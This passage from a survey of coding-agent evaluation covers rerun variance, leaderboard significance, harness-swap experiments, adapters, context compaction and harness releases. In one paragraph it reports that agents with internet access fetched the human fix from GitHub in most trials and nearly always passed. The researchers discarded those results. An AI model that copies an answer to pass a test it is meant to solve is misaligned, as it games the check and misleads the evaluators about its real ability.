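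The flip rate is also a better guide to run variation than a handful of total scores. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the researchers concluded that the average was fairly stable. But their results for repeated attempts imply a flip rate of about 12%. The standard deviation of one run is $\sqrt{f/2n}$, which comes to 1.4 points here. Six scores that close together would turn up only about one time in fifty, so the researchers were probably lucky. (The six runs together solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, nearly twice the average score.)

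All these formulas assume that chance affects each task separately. If a temporary fault at the provider makes thirty trials fail together, McNemar's test may well show a difference. That difference would be real but gone the next day. Spreading reruns over several days helps to tell a temporary fault from a lasting shift.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

A difference has to reach about 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation would push the observed one below the line half the time. To clear the line with 80% probability, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. In Miller's formula for the detectable difference, this becomes

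$$\delta \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}(D) \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured flip rates between reruns of newer models as a control for their harness experiments. The median flip rate was 13% on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.13/45}$, or about 5.4 points. With the same flip rate on 445 tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the detectable difference about 4.8, close to the 5 points that Liu and Han report for their larger set. On that set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a flip rate of only 6% to 8%, which would lower the detectable difference to between 3.3 and 3.8 points.

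For the 45 tasks, the formula gives a detectable difference of 15 points, but it is unreliable with so few flips. A flip rate of 13% means about six flipped tasks. Even if all six went the same way, the difference would be only 13 points, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.03. A split of five to one would be far from significant. Liu and Han calculate that at this flip rate a 13-point difference would be detected only about half the time, and that no difference of any size would be detected with 80% probability. A 40-point drop would still be obvious, because it has to flip at least 40% of the tasks. Small sets of hard tasks can therefore reveal large drops, but not the shifts of a few points that most arguments about drift concern.

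This problem is especially severe for developers who test agents on a task of their own. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each and scored every resulting program on a million flights the agents had not seen. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on the study's accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that telling the harnesses apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

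The researchers ran their models on hosted endpoints and don't claim that the endpoints stayed the same during the experiment. Anyone who reruns a hosted model can keep their own setup fixed, but any unannounced change in how the provider serves the model gets counted as run variation.

### Do Terminal-Bench ranks mean anything?

The post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, on the forum LessWrong, compares 26 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. There was no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of agents with adjacent ranks, or in 23% of all 325 possible pairs. Ranks 5 to 13 fell within five points.

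The author used a bootstrap that draws 89 tasks at random from the original 89, allowing repeats, and keeps all trials of a task together. It recalculates the difference between two agents for each of many draws, which shows how much the difference depends on the tasks. This is a sound choice for a ranking because it includes task-sampling variation. Keeping the trials together is also important because five attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at five tasks. The author estimates that treating all trials as independent would halve the width of the intervals. That fits the reported correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between trials of the same task, which, with five trials per task, would make those intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

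With 325 comparisons, about 16 would look significant by chance even if all the agents were equally good. The author therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to 5%. The correction probably had little effect on the ties between neighbours, because when three-quarters of all pairs differ clearly, it only lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.04. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) offers the same correction.

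The paper's description of the 23% as "statistically equivalent" is its weak point, because a test with too few tasks can miss a real difference, and 89 is not many. Two agents are shown to be equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within a margin small enough not to matter, say two points either way. Liu and Han apply this stricter standard. The result for neighbours is also less surprising than it sounds, because sorting 26 agents by score puts the most similar ones next to each other. The results suggest that a lead of one place on this leaderboard means very little, but that most pairs further apart do differ.

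Terminal-Bench publishes much narrower margins than this analysis suggests. The top six scores on its version 2.1 leaderboard run from 78.4% to 83.8%, with margins of 1.1 to 1.5 points. Wang criticises these intervals for leaving out task sampling, and a rough calculation for the top score supports him. If trials are as strongly correlated as in version 2.0, run variation alone gives a standard error of 0.8 to 1.2 points, which matches the published margin. Adding task sampling raises it to 3.0 to 3.6 points. The published margins are therefore about right for rerunning the top agent to check for drift, but far too narrow for judging whether it is better than the sixth-place agent.

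## Experiments that swap the whole harness

In a harness-swap experiment, one team runs the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks and grades all the results the same way. This isolates the harness's effect better than comparing leaderboard entries for the same model, which usually differ in more than the harness. The results of these experiments differ sharply. Two benchmarks published in May and June 2026 reported gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses, while Liu and Han found that most gaps on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than 5 points.

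### Two benchmarks with large gaps

Harness-Bench tests agents on general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Liu and Han report that in its first version, the scores of six harnesses running the same set of models spanned 23.8 points. That version had 106 tasks and eight models, according to Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness*. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, have since expanded it to 300 tasks, seven harnesses and ten models, and the harnesses' average scores now range from 59.7 to 66.3, a gap of 6.6 points. It's unclear why the gap shrank, because the tasks, models and harnesses all changed. However, at least two of the original harnesses, Moltis and NullClaw, are no longer included, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the lowest-scoring harness.

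Yao and colleagues divide each task into three to seven parts and give credit for each part the agent completes, so these scores are not pass rates. On the 274 tasks that need no images or other media, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

The other large gap comes from ordinary bug fixing. For *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages to test general-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw, which people mostly use for everyday assistant work. The first version of the paper reported a gap of 27.4 points across five harnesses with Qwen 3.6-flash, the smaller of two models. The gap with the other model, GLM 5.1, was 12.5 points, according to besthub.dev's *How Harness Design Alters Coding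 Agent Scores*.

In the revised version, Zheng and colleagues ran each of seven harnesses with each of three models three times. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring harnesses is now 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points for each of the other two models. Much of it comes from GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, which had the lowest score and the lowest cost with every model. Without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, an automatically modified version of it, the gap falls to 10.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and to 4.4 and 5.6 points for the other two.

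The Hermes Agent harness came first with all three models, beating OpenClaw by 1.9 points each time. If reruns flip about 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's experiment, that lead, averaged over the three models, has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Hermes Agent therefore quite likely has a small, consistent advantage on these tasks.

### What an adapter does

The SWE-bench grader requires a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. OpenClaw doesn't produce one by itself, so it needs an adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. The adapter starts the agent in the task's container, sends it the issue and returns the result in a form the grader accepts.

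Zheng and colleagues compared two adapters for OpenClaw, both with GLM 5.1. The minimal one put the agent in the container, sent the task and left the model to write the patch as text. The full one let the model edit the files with its tools, and a script then generated the patch from the repository's git state. The minimal adapter scored 19.3% and the full one 71.2%, averaged over three runs. (The first version reported 19.1% and 73.4%.)

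With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the repository, since a wrong line number or a missing final newline is enough to break a patch. About 63% of the patches that did apply solved the task. The model could evidently fix many of the bugs but often failed to write the fix in the required format.

This 52-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between harnesses in the same study, although neither the model nor OpenClaw had changed. Every harness in these comparisons needs an adapter. If a team knows one harness better than the others, or spends more time debugging its adapter, that harness will score higher for reasons unrelated to its design. Zheng and colleagues limited this problem by using the same prompt, containers, one-hour time limit and patch script for every harness. These controls rule out the patch-writing failure as a cause of their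 main results, but each adapter still configures its own harness, and a poor setting would be mistaken for a weakness in the harness.

In Claw-SWE-Bench, the adapter code is part of the benchmark, so pinning the harness version doesn't pin the adapter. Updating the benchmark software could also change the score, even if the model and harness versions stay the same.

### Swapping harnesses compared with rerunning one

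Liu and Han tested whether swapping the harness changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does. They used three harnesses as their developers ship them. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode give the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, add long system prompts, and compress the history when it grows. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never compresses the history.

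Seven models ran in all three harnesses: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its successor V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview and Claude Opus 5.5. All seven attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators estimated would take more than an hour. Four also attempted 447 easier tasks, about 445 of which could be scored. Every model had at least one rerun, and five had reruns in all three harnesses.

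The agents had no internet access. In earlier runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the human fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials. Of the scored trials in which a model fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those in which it never used the network. Liu and Han threw out all those results because a harness with a convenient web tool could have scored higher without being better at programming.

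On the 45 hard tasks, each harness had the highest pass rate with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and every 95% interval included zero. The larger set gives tighter estimates. The table shows the difference in points between the first and second harness named, with its 90% interval. (The Opus row covers only the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.)

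| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

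Eight of the twelve intervals rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The four exceptions all involve OpenCode and a Qwen model. The difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averages 0.2 points over the four models, and its interval lies within 2 points of zero. This is surprisingly small, given that Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's take up about 800.

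The bound for Opus 5.5 is of limited use because the model solved 93% to 95% of these tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to raise the score. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, led by about 2 points. That lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Claude Code may still have a small advantage with Anthropic's model.

The experiment also shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode (corrected p = 0.024). Anyone who had only the second run would probably have reported a harness effect. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

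### What the flip rates can show

On the hard tasks, a harness swap flipped 13% of outcomes at the median, the same as a rerun, while a model swap flipped 26%. Liu and Han also compared which source files two trials changed, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same files. The similarity was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness swaps and 0.74 for model swaps.

The matching flip rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harness can improve a score without changing the flip rate. Suppose a new harness raises the chance of solving a task from 50% to 60%. The outcomes of two runs in the old harness differ half the time. The outcomes of one run in each harness also differ half the time, because $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. The intervals in the table are therefore better evidence that most harness effects are small.

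Liu and Han also checked whether one harness reliably does better on particular tasks. Using the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which the same two harnesses' results on a task differed in both runs. The same harness did better both times in 5 of them, about what chance would produce. When the two models were compared instead, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases. That isn't significant either (p = 0.30), so the test is probably too small to detect even the effect of changing the model.

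### Where OpenCode falls behind and where it leads

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on the larger task set. Liu and Han suspected its output cap, which limits a single reply to 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasons for longer than that, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue after a cutoff. This ended 34 trials, 33 of which failed, usually before the agent had edited anything. Claude Code's cap cut off replies in 52 trials, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue and lost only one trial this way.

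To test the explanation, they took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the cap and ran each one twice with the original cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Successful trials rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The higher cap did better on 18 tasks and worse on 8 (p = 0.076). Even if the gain is real, it is only 6.5 tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the larger task set. The cap probably makes OpenCode fail some tasks, but this test doesn't show that it explains most of the deficit.

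A second test added Claude Code's "continue" prompt to OpenCode. On 41 tasks that had failed at the cap, the pass rate was 58.5% without the prompt and 63.4% with it, again not a significant difference (p = 0.29). Unmodified OpenCode solved more than half of these tasks on a new attempt, so hitting the cap was partly bad luck. On the hard tasks, where some OpenCode trials had run out of time, a longer time limit raised the number of successful trials only from 31 to 32 out of 89.

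With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best of the three harnesses on the hard tasks, solving 27 of 45 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead was 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Chance has probably exaggerated this lead, because it is the largest of 21 differences and the task set is small. On the larger set, the lead was under 2 points. The evidence for OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is much stronger.

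### Changes inside Claude Code

Liu and Han also changed Claude Code while keeping the model, Claude Opus 5, the same. In three unchanged runs, it solved 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 hard tasks. It solved 36 and 37 without its file-editing tools, and 34 without the command line. A release from a year earlier also solved 34, at less than half the cost, because it doesn't turn on extended reasoning by default. With so few tasks, these results can't rule out an effect of several points, but they suggest that a strong model is unlikely to depend heavily on any one of these tools.

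When reasoning was turned off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent's score on the hard tasks fell 11.1 points, while Claude Code's rose 2.2 and OpenCode's rose 3.4. If a provider reduced this model's reasoning, scores could therefore drop visibly in one harness but not in another.

### Similar scores at different costs

The harnesses differed more in cost than in pass rate, but only with some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per trial as OpenCode. It solved 41 tasks over two runs and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Although mini-SWE-agent sends the least text at the start, it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its history kept growing over 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude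 Code.

A large difference in token use can become a difference in score once an evaluator sets a token budget. Liu and Han regraded finished trials as failures if they had used more than about 7,900 output tokens. Without the limit, the three harnesses had scored 82.7%, 82.7% and 82.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With it, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The agents didn't know about the limit, so they couldn't adapt to it, and a real budget might lower scores less. Even so, two studies of the same harnesses could reach opposite conclusions because only one set a tight budget.

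Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, likewise found similar pass rates but very different token counts. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With Qwen, the harnesses scored between 48% and 50%. With MiniMax, Goose scored 38% and the other two 46%, and the 95% interval for the gap just reaches zero. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, which may have made them more alike than the products people use.

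OpenCode reportedly used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this figure is doubtful. Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that sends its whole history with every request. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose.

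### The interaction between model and harness

There is an interaction when the effect of a harness depends on the model. Yao and colleagues measure it by comparing the score of each pairing with what the averages would predict:

$$I_{mh} = \bar Q_{mh} - \bar Q_{m\cdot} - \bar Q_{\cdot h} + \bar Q_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $\bar Q_{mh}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, $\bar Q_{m\cdot}$ is the model's average over all harnesses, $\bar Q_{\cdot h}$ is the harness's average over all models, and $\bar Q_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the overall average. For Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, the score expected from these averages is $52.8 + 62.5 - 65.0 = 50.3$. The actual score was 25.9, so the interaction is about −24 points.

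Part of the problem was that Goose has no dedicated tool for reading text files. Other models use the command line instead, but Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a file-reading tool that didn't exist. It did so in only 33 of the 261 trials the researchers inspected, so these calls can't explain the 39-point gap by themselves. In other trials, the model worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the files.

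Goose's pairing with Qwen3.8-27B distorts its average. Across all ten models, Goose trails OpenCode by 4.9 points on the 274 general tasks, but the gap falls to 1.1 points when Qwen3.8-27B is excluded.

Some of the largest gaps appear when a model runs in another company's harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.7 lost 18.5 points from the same change, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. Training may explain why some models vary more than others. Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that models trained on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while untuned base models varied far less.

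In reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues, the effect of switching harnesses differed between models by more than chance can explain. Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, while Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points lower. Nano-agent and R2E-Gym are research harnesses, which may have had less testing across different models than Claude Code or OpenCode.

Serious mismatches between models and widely used harnesses seem to be uncommon. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the remaining tasks. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. So most of the apparent differences in which harness suits which model didn't carry over to new tasks, at least for average scores.

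### How far the designs explain the disagreement

The choice of harnesses is probably the main reason the gaps differ so much between studies. Liu and Han compared three well-tested coding harnesses, while the comparisons with the largest gaps included general assistants, a token-saving harness and at least one serious mismatch. Comparing more harnesses also widens the gap between best and worst. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, five harnesses spanned 4.9 points with the model fixed, and twelve models spanned 16.8 points with the harness fixed. The larger number of models explains only part of that difference, since twelve random draws from one distribution span on average about 1.4 times as much as five. By contrast, *How good is your harness?* reports that picking the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained about as much as picking the best model, though that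 gain also depends on how bad the alternatives are.

Scores from single runs are noisy, which widens the smaller gaps. If each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, seven equally good harnesses would span about 4 points on average, so much of the 5-to-9.5-point range in Harness-Bench could be chance. The 39-point gap is far too large to be chance, and so is the 24-point gap in Claw-SWE-Bench, which comes from averages of three runs. Adapter settings may have contributed to the 24-point gap.

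Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. Yao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much that score varied across harnesses, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. But in PolyWorkBench the strong Claude models varied most and GLM-5.1 hardly varied, so a model's strength can't be the only factor.

There is less evidence on how task type affects the gaps between harnesses. They were often wider on Harness-Bench's 26 multimodal tasks, where Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. With so few tasks and one run each, those scores are very uncertain. Liu and Han found differences of less than 2 points between harnesses on 400 spreadsheet tasks, but they tested only one model.

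A harness effect can look smaller than it is when it is reported as a share of variance. Liu and Han cite an analysis by Srinivasan in which the choice of agent accounts for less than 3% of the variation in outcomes, and the combination of agent and task for 7% to 23%. Whether one trial succeeds depends mostly on the task and luck, so even an important difference between agents explains very little of the variation. If half of all trials run in a harness that solves 60% of tasks and half in one that solves 50%, the harness accounts for only 1% of the variance, yet a 10-point difference would reorder most leaderboards.

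Even when an evaluator keeps the same harness, the choice of harness can affect whether they notice a model change. DeepSeek has retired V4-Flash and now serves V4.1-Flash under the same API name. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, the old model solved 19 of 45 in OpenCode and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs, so an evaluator tracking that name would have seen a jump of 18 percentage points. In mini-SWE-agent, the old model solved 22 and the new one solved 21 and 20, which would not have looked unusual.

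## Experiments that change one part of a harness or follow its releases

Swapping one harness for another changes the prompt, the tools and the handling of history at once, so even a large gap in scores doesn't show which part caused it. A harness update usually changes only a few of these parts and keeps the name. Experiments that change one part of a harness at a time, or run successive releases of one harness with the same model, come closer to showing the effect of such an update.

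Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* so that they could change its tools, planning and context management separately. They ran four open-weight models on their own servers: Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. They tested each setting once on SWE-bench Verified and once on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

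### The tool interface

SWE-agent (2024) began this line of experiments by giving models commands designed for them instead of an ordinary shell. Fan and colleagues compared a command line alone with a set of eight tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, fetching web pages and running commands. The table gives pass rates.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: all tools | Command line only | Terminal-Bench 2.1: all tools | Command line only |
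|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools from its training that the harness no longer offered. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line trials ended after such a call, and the average trial length fell from 71 turns to 15. The largest model did slightly better with the command line alone and cost less than half as much on SWE-bench Verified, apparently because it combined several operations in one command.

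Mistral-Medium-3.5's results show that a model's strength isn't the only factor. It lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, where 32.8% of its command-line trials ended before it had edited any file, up from 1.2%. If those tasks were about as easy as the rest, the trials without edits account for nearly all of the loss. Its gain on Terminal-Bench is only six tasks, which could be chance.

The command-line version also lost two safeguards, an automatic check of the code after each edit and a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole interface and not just the number of tools. It still shows how much a harness update could change a score by renaming or removing a tool. A strong model may be unaffected, as when Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Opus 5, but a model that depends on the old names could lose a large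 part of its score.

### Long outputs and long histories

A harness can limit what the model reads in two ways. Truncation cuts a long tool output before it reaches the model, which may then use another turn to look for the missing part. Compaction shortens or summarises older turns. A harness that never compacts will eventually fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, and this may end the trial.

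Fan and colleagues compared no compaction with four compaction methods: replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder, doing the same but letting the model retrieve the original, having the model summarise old turns, and combining all three. With a 32k-token window and no compaction, 79% of SWE-bench Verified trials overflowed. Every method prevented all overflows, and the pass rate rose by an average of 35.7 points. With a 128k window, only 9% of trials overflowed without compaction, and the gain was 2.7 points.

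With the small window and no compaction, Nemotron-3 550B solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks than the 30B model, 6.4% against 9.4%. At 128k, the 550B model solved 59.8% and the 30B model solved 24.8%.

The choice of method mattered much less. At any given window size, the best and worst methods on SWE-bench Verified were less than 4 points apart, with one exception of 7.0 points, and four identical single runs could easily differ by that much. The models almost never retrieved a removed output, and having the option didn't raise their scores.

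*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one harness, Yuj. The control keeps the full history and stops the trial when the history fills the context window, even if the fix is unfinished. The treatment starts shortening old tool outputs once the prompt takes up half the window. It leaves the four newest outputs whole and keeps only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the space allowed for each as its age doubles. In one Django task, an output of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The treatment also warns the model when it repeats a failing command or keeps reading without editing, and it prevents a few common command errors.

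Lewis ran both configurations with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one trial per task and a 480-second limit. The last two columns count the tasks that only one configuration solved.

| Window (tokens) | Control solved | Treatment solved | Only treatment | Only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

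The treatment raised the pass rate by 17 points in the smallest window. It made no visible difference in the largest window, where 11% of tasks switched between passing and failing, about as many as in an ordinary rerun. Three other models also solved more tasks with the treatment in the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53.

Lewis didn't test shortening, warnings and command fixes separately, so the gain from 43 to 72 can't be attributed to any one of them. Much of it probably comes from the control's harsh stopping rule. The treatment kept working after the control had run out of room, and took 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the control. Lewis also developed the settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, which may have made them look better than they are.

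Both experiments suggest that changing compaction has little effect unless trials come close to filling the context window. The same harness update could therefore be harmless on short bug fixes but lower scores on long tasks, or with a provider that allows less context than the evaluator assumes. Neither experiment tested truncation of new outputs, because Fan and colleagues cut outputs at 24,000 characters in all settings and Lewis handled new outputs the same way in both configurations.

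### The stopping rule

A step limit can lower an agent's score without changing anything the agent does before reaching the limit. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), the model SWE-agent-LM-32B had to write a missing method in the Django repository. It scored 39.6 when limited to 10 steps and 63.5 when limited to 75. At 10 steps, the score mostly reflected how quickly the model could find its way around the repository.

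Some stopping rules are harder to spot than a step limit. For example, the harness built by Fan and colleagues ends a trial after eight identical failing calls in a row. Lowering that number would save tokens but would also end some trials in which the model was about to try something else. The trial log should show why each trial ended, so an evaluator can check the effect of a stopping rule more easily than the effect of a change in wording.

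### The system prompt and planning

The system prompt goes to the model with every request, so one added sentence can change how long the model explores, whether it runs the tests and how much it writes. Few experiments isolate the effect of this wording. The best-documented case, covered below among the providers' reports, is the verbosity instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a playbook of advice drawn from trials on Terminal-Bench 2 didn't transfer to SWE-bench Verified. ACE, a method for improving harnesses automatically, had compiled the playbook and added it to every prompt. With the playbook, the harness scored lower on SWE-bench Verified and used more tokens than the original harness.

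Fan and colleagues tested a planning feature that combines instructions in the system prompt, a tool for updating the plan, and a copy of the current plan in every request. It raised Nemotron-3 30B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because the agent stopped early less often. The share of that model's trials that ended before it had edited a file fell from 69% to 28%. The three stronger models scored between 0.4 and 2.6 points lower with planning, but none of these differences was significant. For two of them, the 550B model and Mistral-Medium-3.5, planning cut costs by about 30%, largely because they spent fewer turns checking their work after an edit.

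In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) got larger gains by adding a planning step. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code, where it solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan and 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. They attribute the 15-point gain entirely to the quality of the plan. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the repository beforehand, so Sonnet may have done much of the bug-finding.

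### Models trained in one harness

Developers often train open-weight models on recorded trials from a single harness, usually OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four of these models, and the two base models they were trained from, in four harnesses. The table gives their pass rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
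| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite is the Nebius model's fall from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Other models in the table lost more. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read its tool calls, so most of its trials contained no usable action. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent even though its developers had trained it on several formats.

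Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the specialised training causes these losses, because the base models vary less. The base models do vary less when measured in points, but Qwen3-32B still fell by 21 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, more than SWE-Lego did. Some of each loss may also come from differences in the evaluation, because the OpenHands scores of the four specialised models are published figures, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three harnesses themselves.

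Their own training experiment avoids that problem. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful trials recorded in Claude Code and tested it before and after. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Each score seems to come from a single run, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance, but most of the improvement clearly did not carry over to the other two harnesses.

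*Orchard* (2026) reports that Scale-SWE, a model that scores 64.0% in OpenHands, produced no valid output in two other harnesses. In *CoTrace* (2026), a trained model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent, ten points less than before training. In a harness developed alongside it, the same model solved 35.0%, and the number of trials that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. An evaluator with only the mini-SWE-agent scores would have concluded that training had seriously damaged the model.

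The training method also seems to affect how well a model works in an unfamiliar harness. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained on recorded trials made valid submissions on 17.7% of machine-learning tasks in such a harness. A version trained with the paper's own method, which uses artificial practice environments, did so on 83.9%.

Specialised models are therefore risky to monitor through a harness that updates itself, because an update could change the conventions the model learned. The one direct test found no drop in score. The model that Thangarajah and colleagues had trained on Claude Code 2.0.76 scored 52.8% in that version and 54.6% in 2.1.73, although the newer version had different tool descriptions. Liu and Han likewise found that, with Opus 5, a year-old Claude Code release scored about the same as the current one.

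### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source harnesses. OpenCode had 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Most of these command-line agents update themselves or prompt the user to upgrade.

The weekly counts overstate how often a user's harness changes, since they appear to include previews and nightly builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 44 were stable, or roughly 1.5 a week. Even at that rate, about 20 stable releases would come out between an evaluation in March and another in June.

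For the main experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues served one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on their own machine and ran it in 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3. They tested each release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, allowing 600 seconds per trial, for a total of 3,500 trials. They left out v0.0.11 because a bug made many of its tools unavailable. That is reasonable for studying normal development, but it removes the kind of release that would lower a benchmark score the most.

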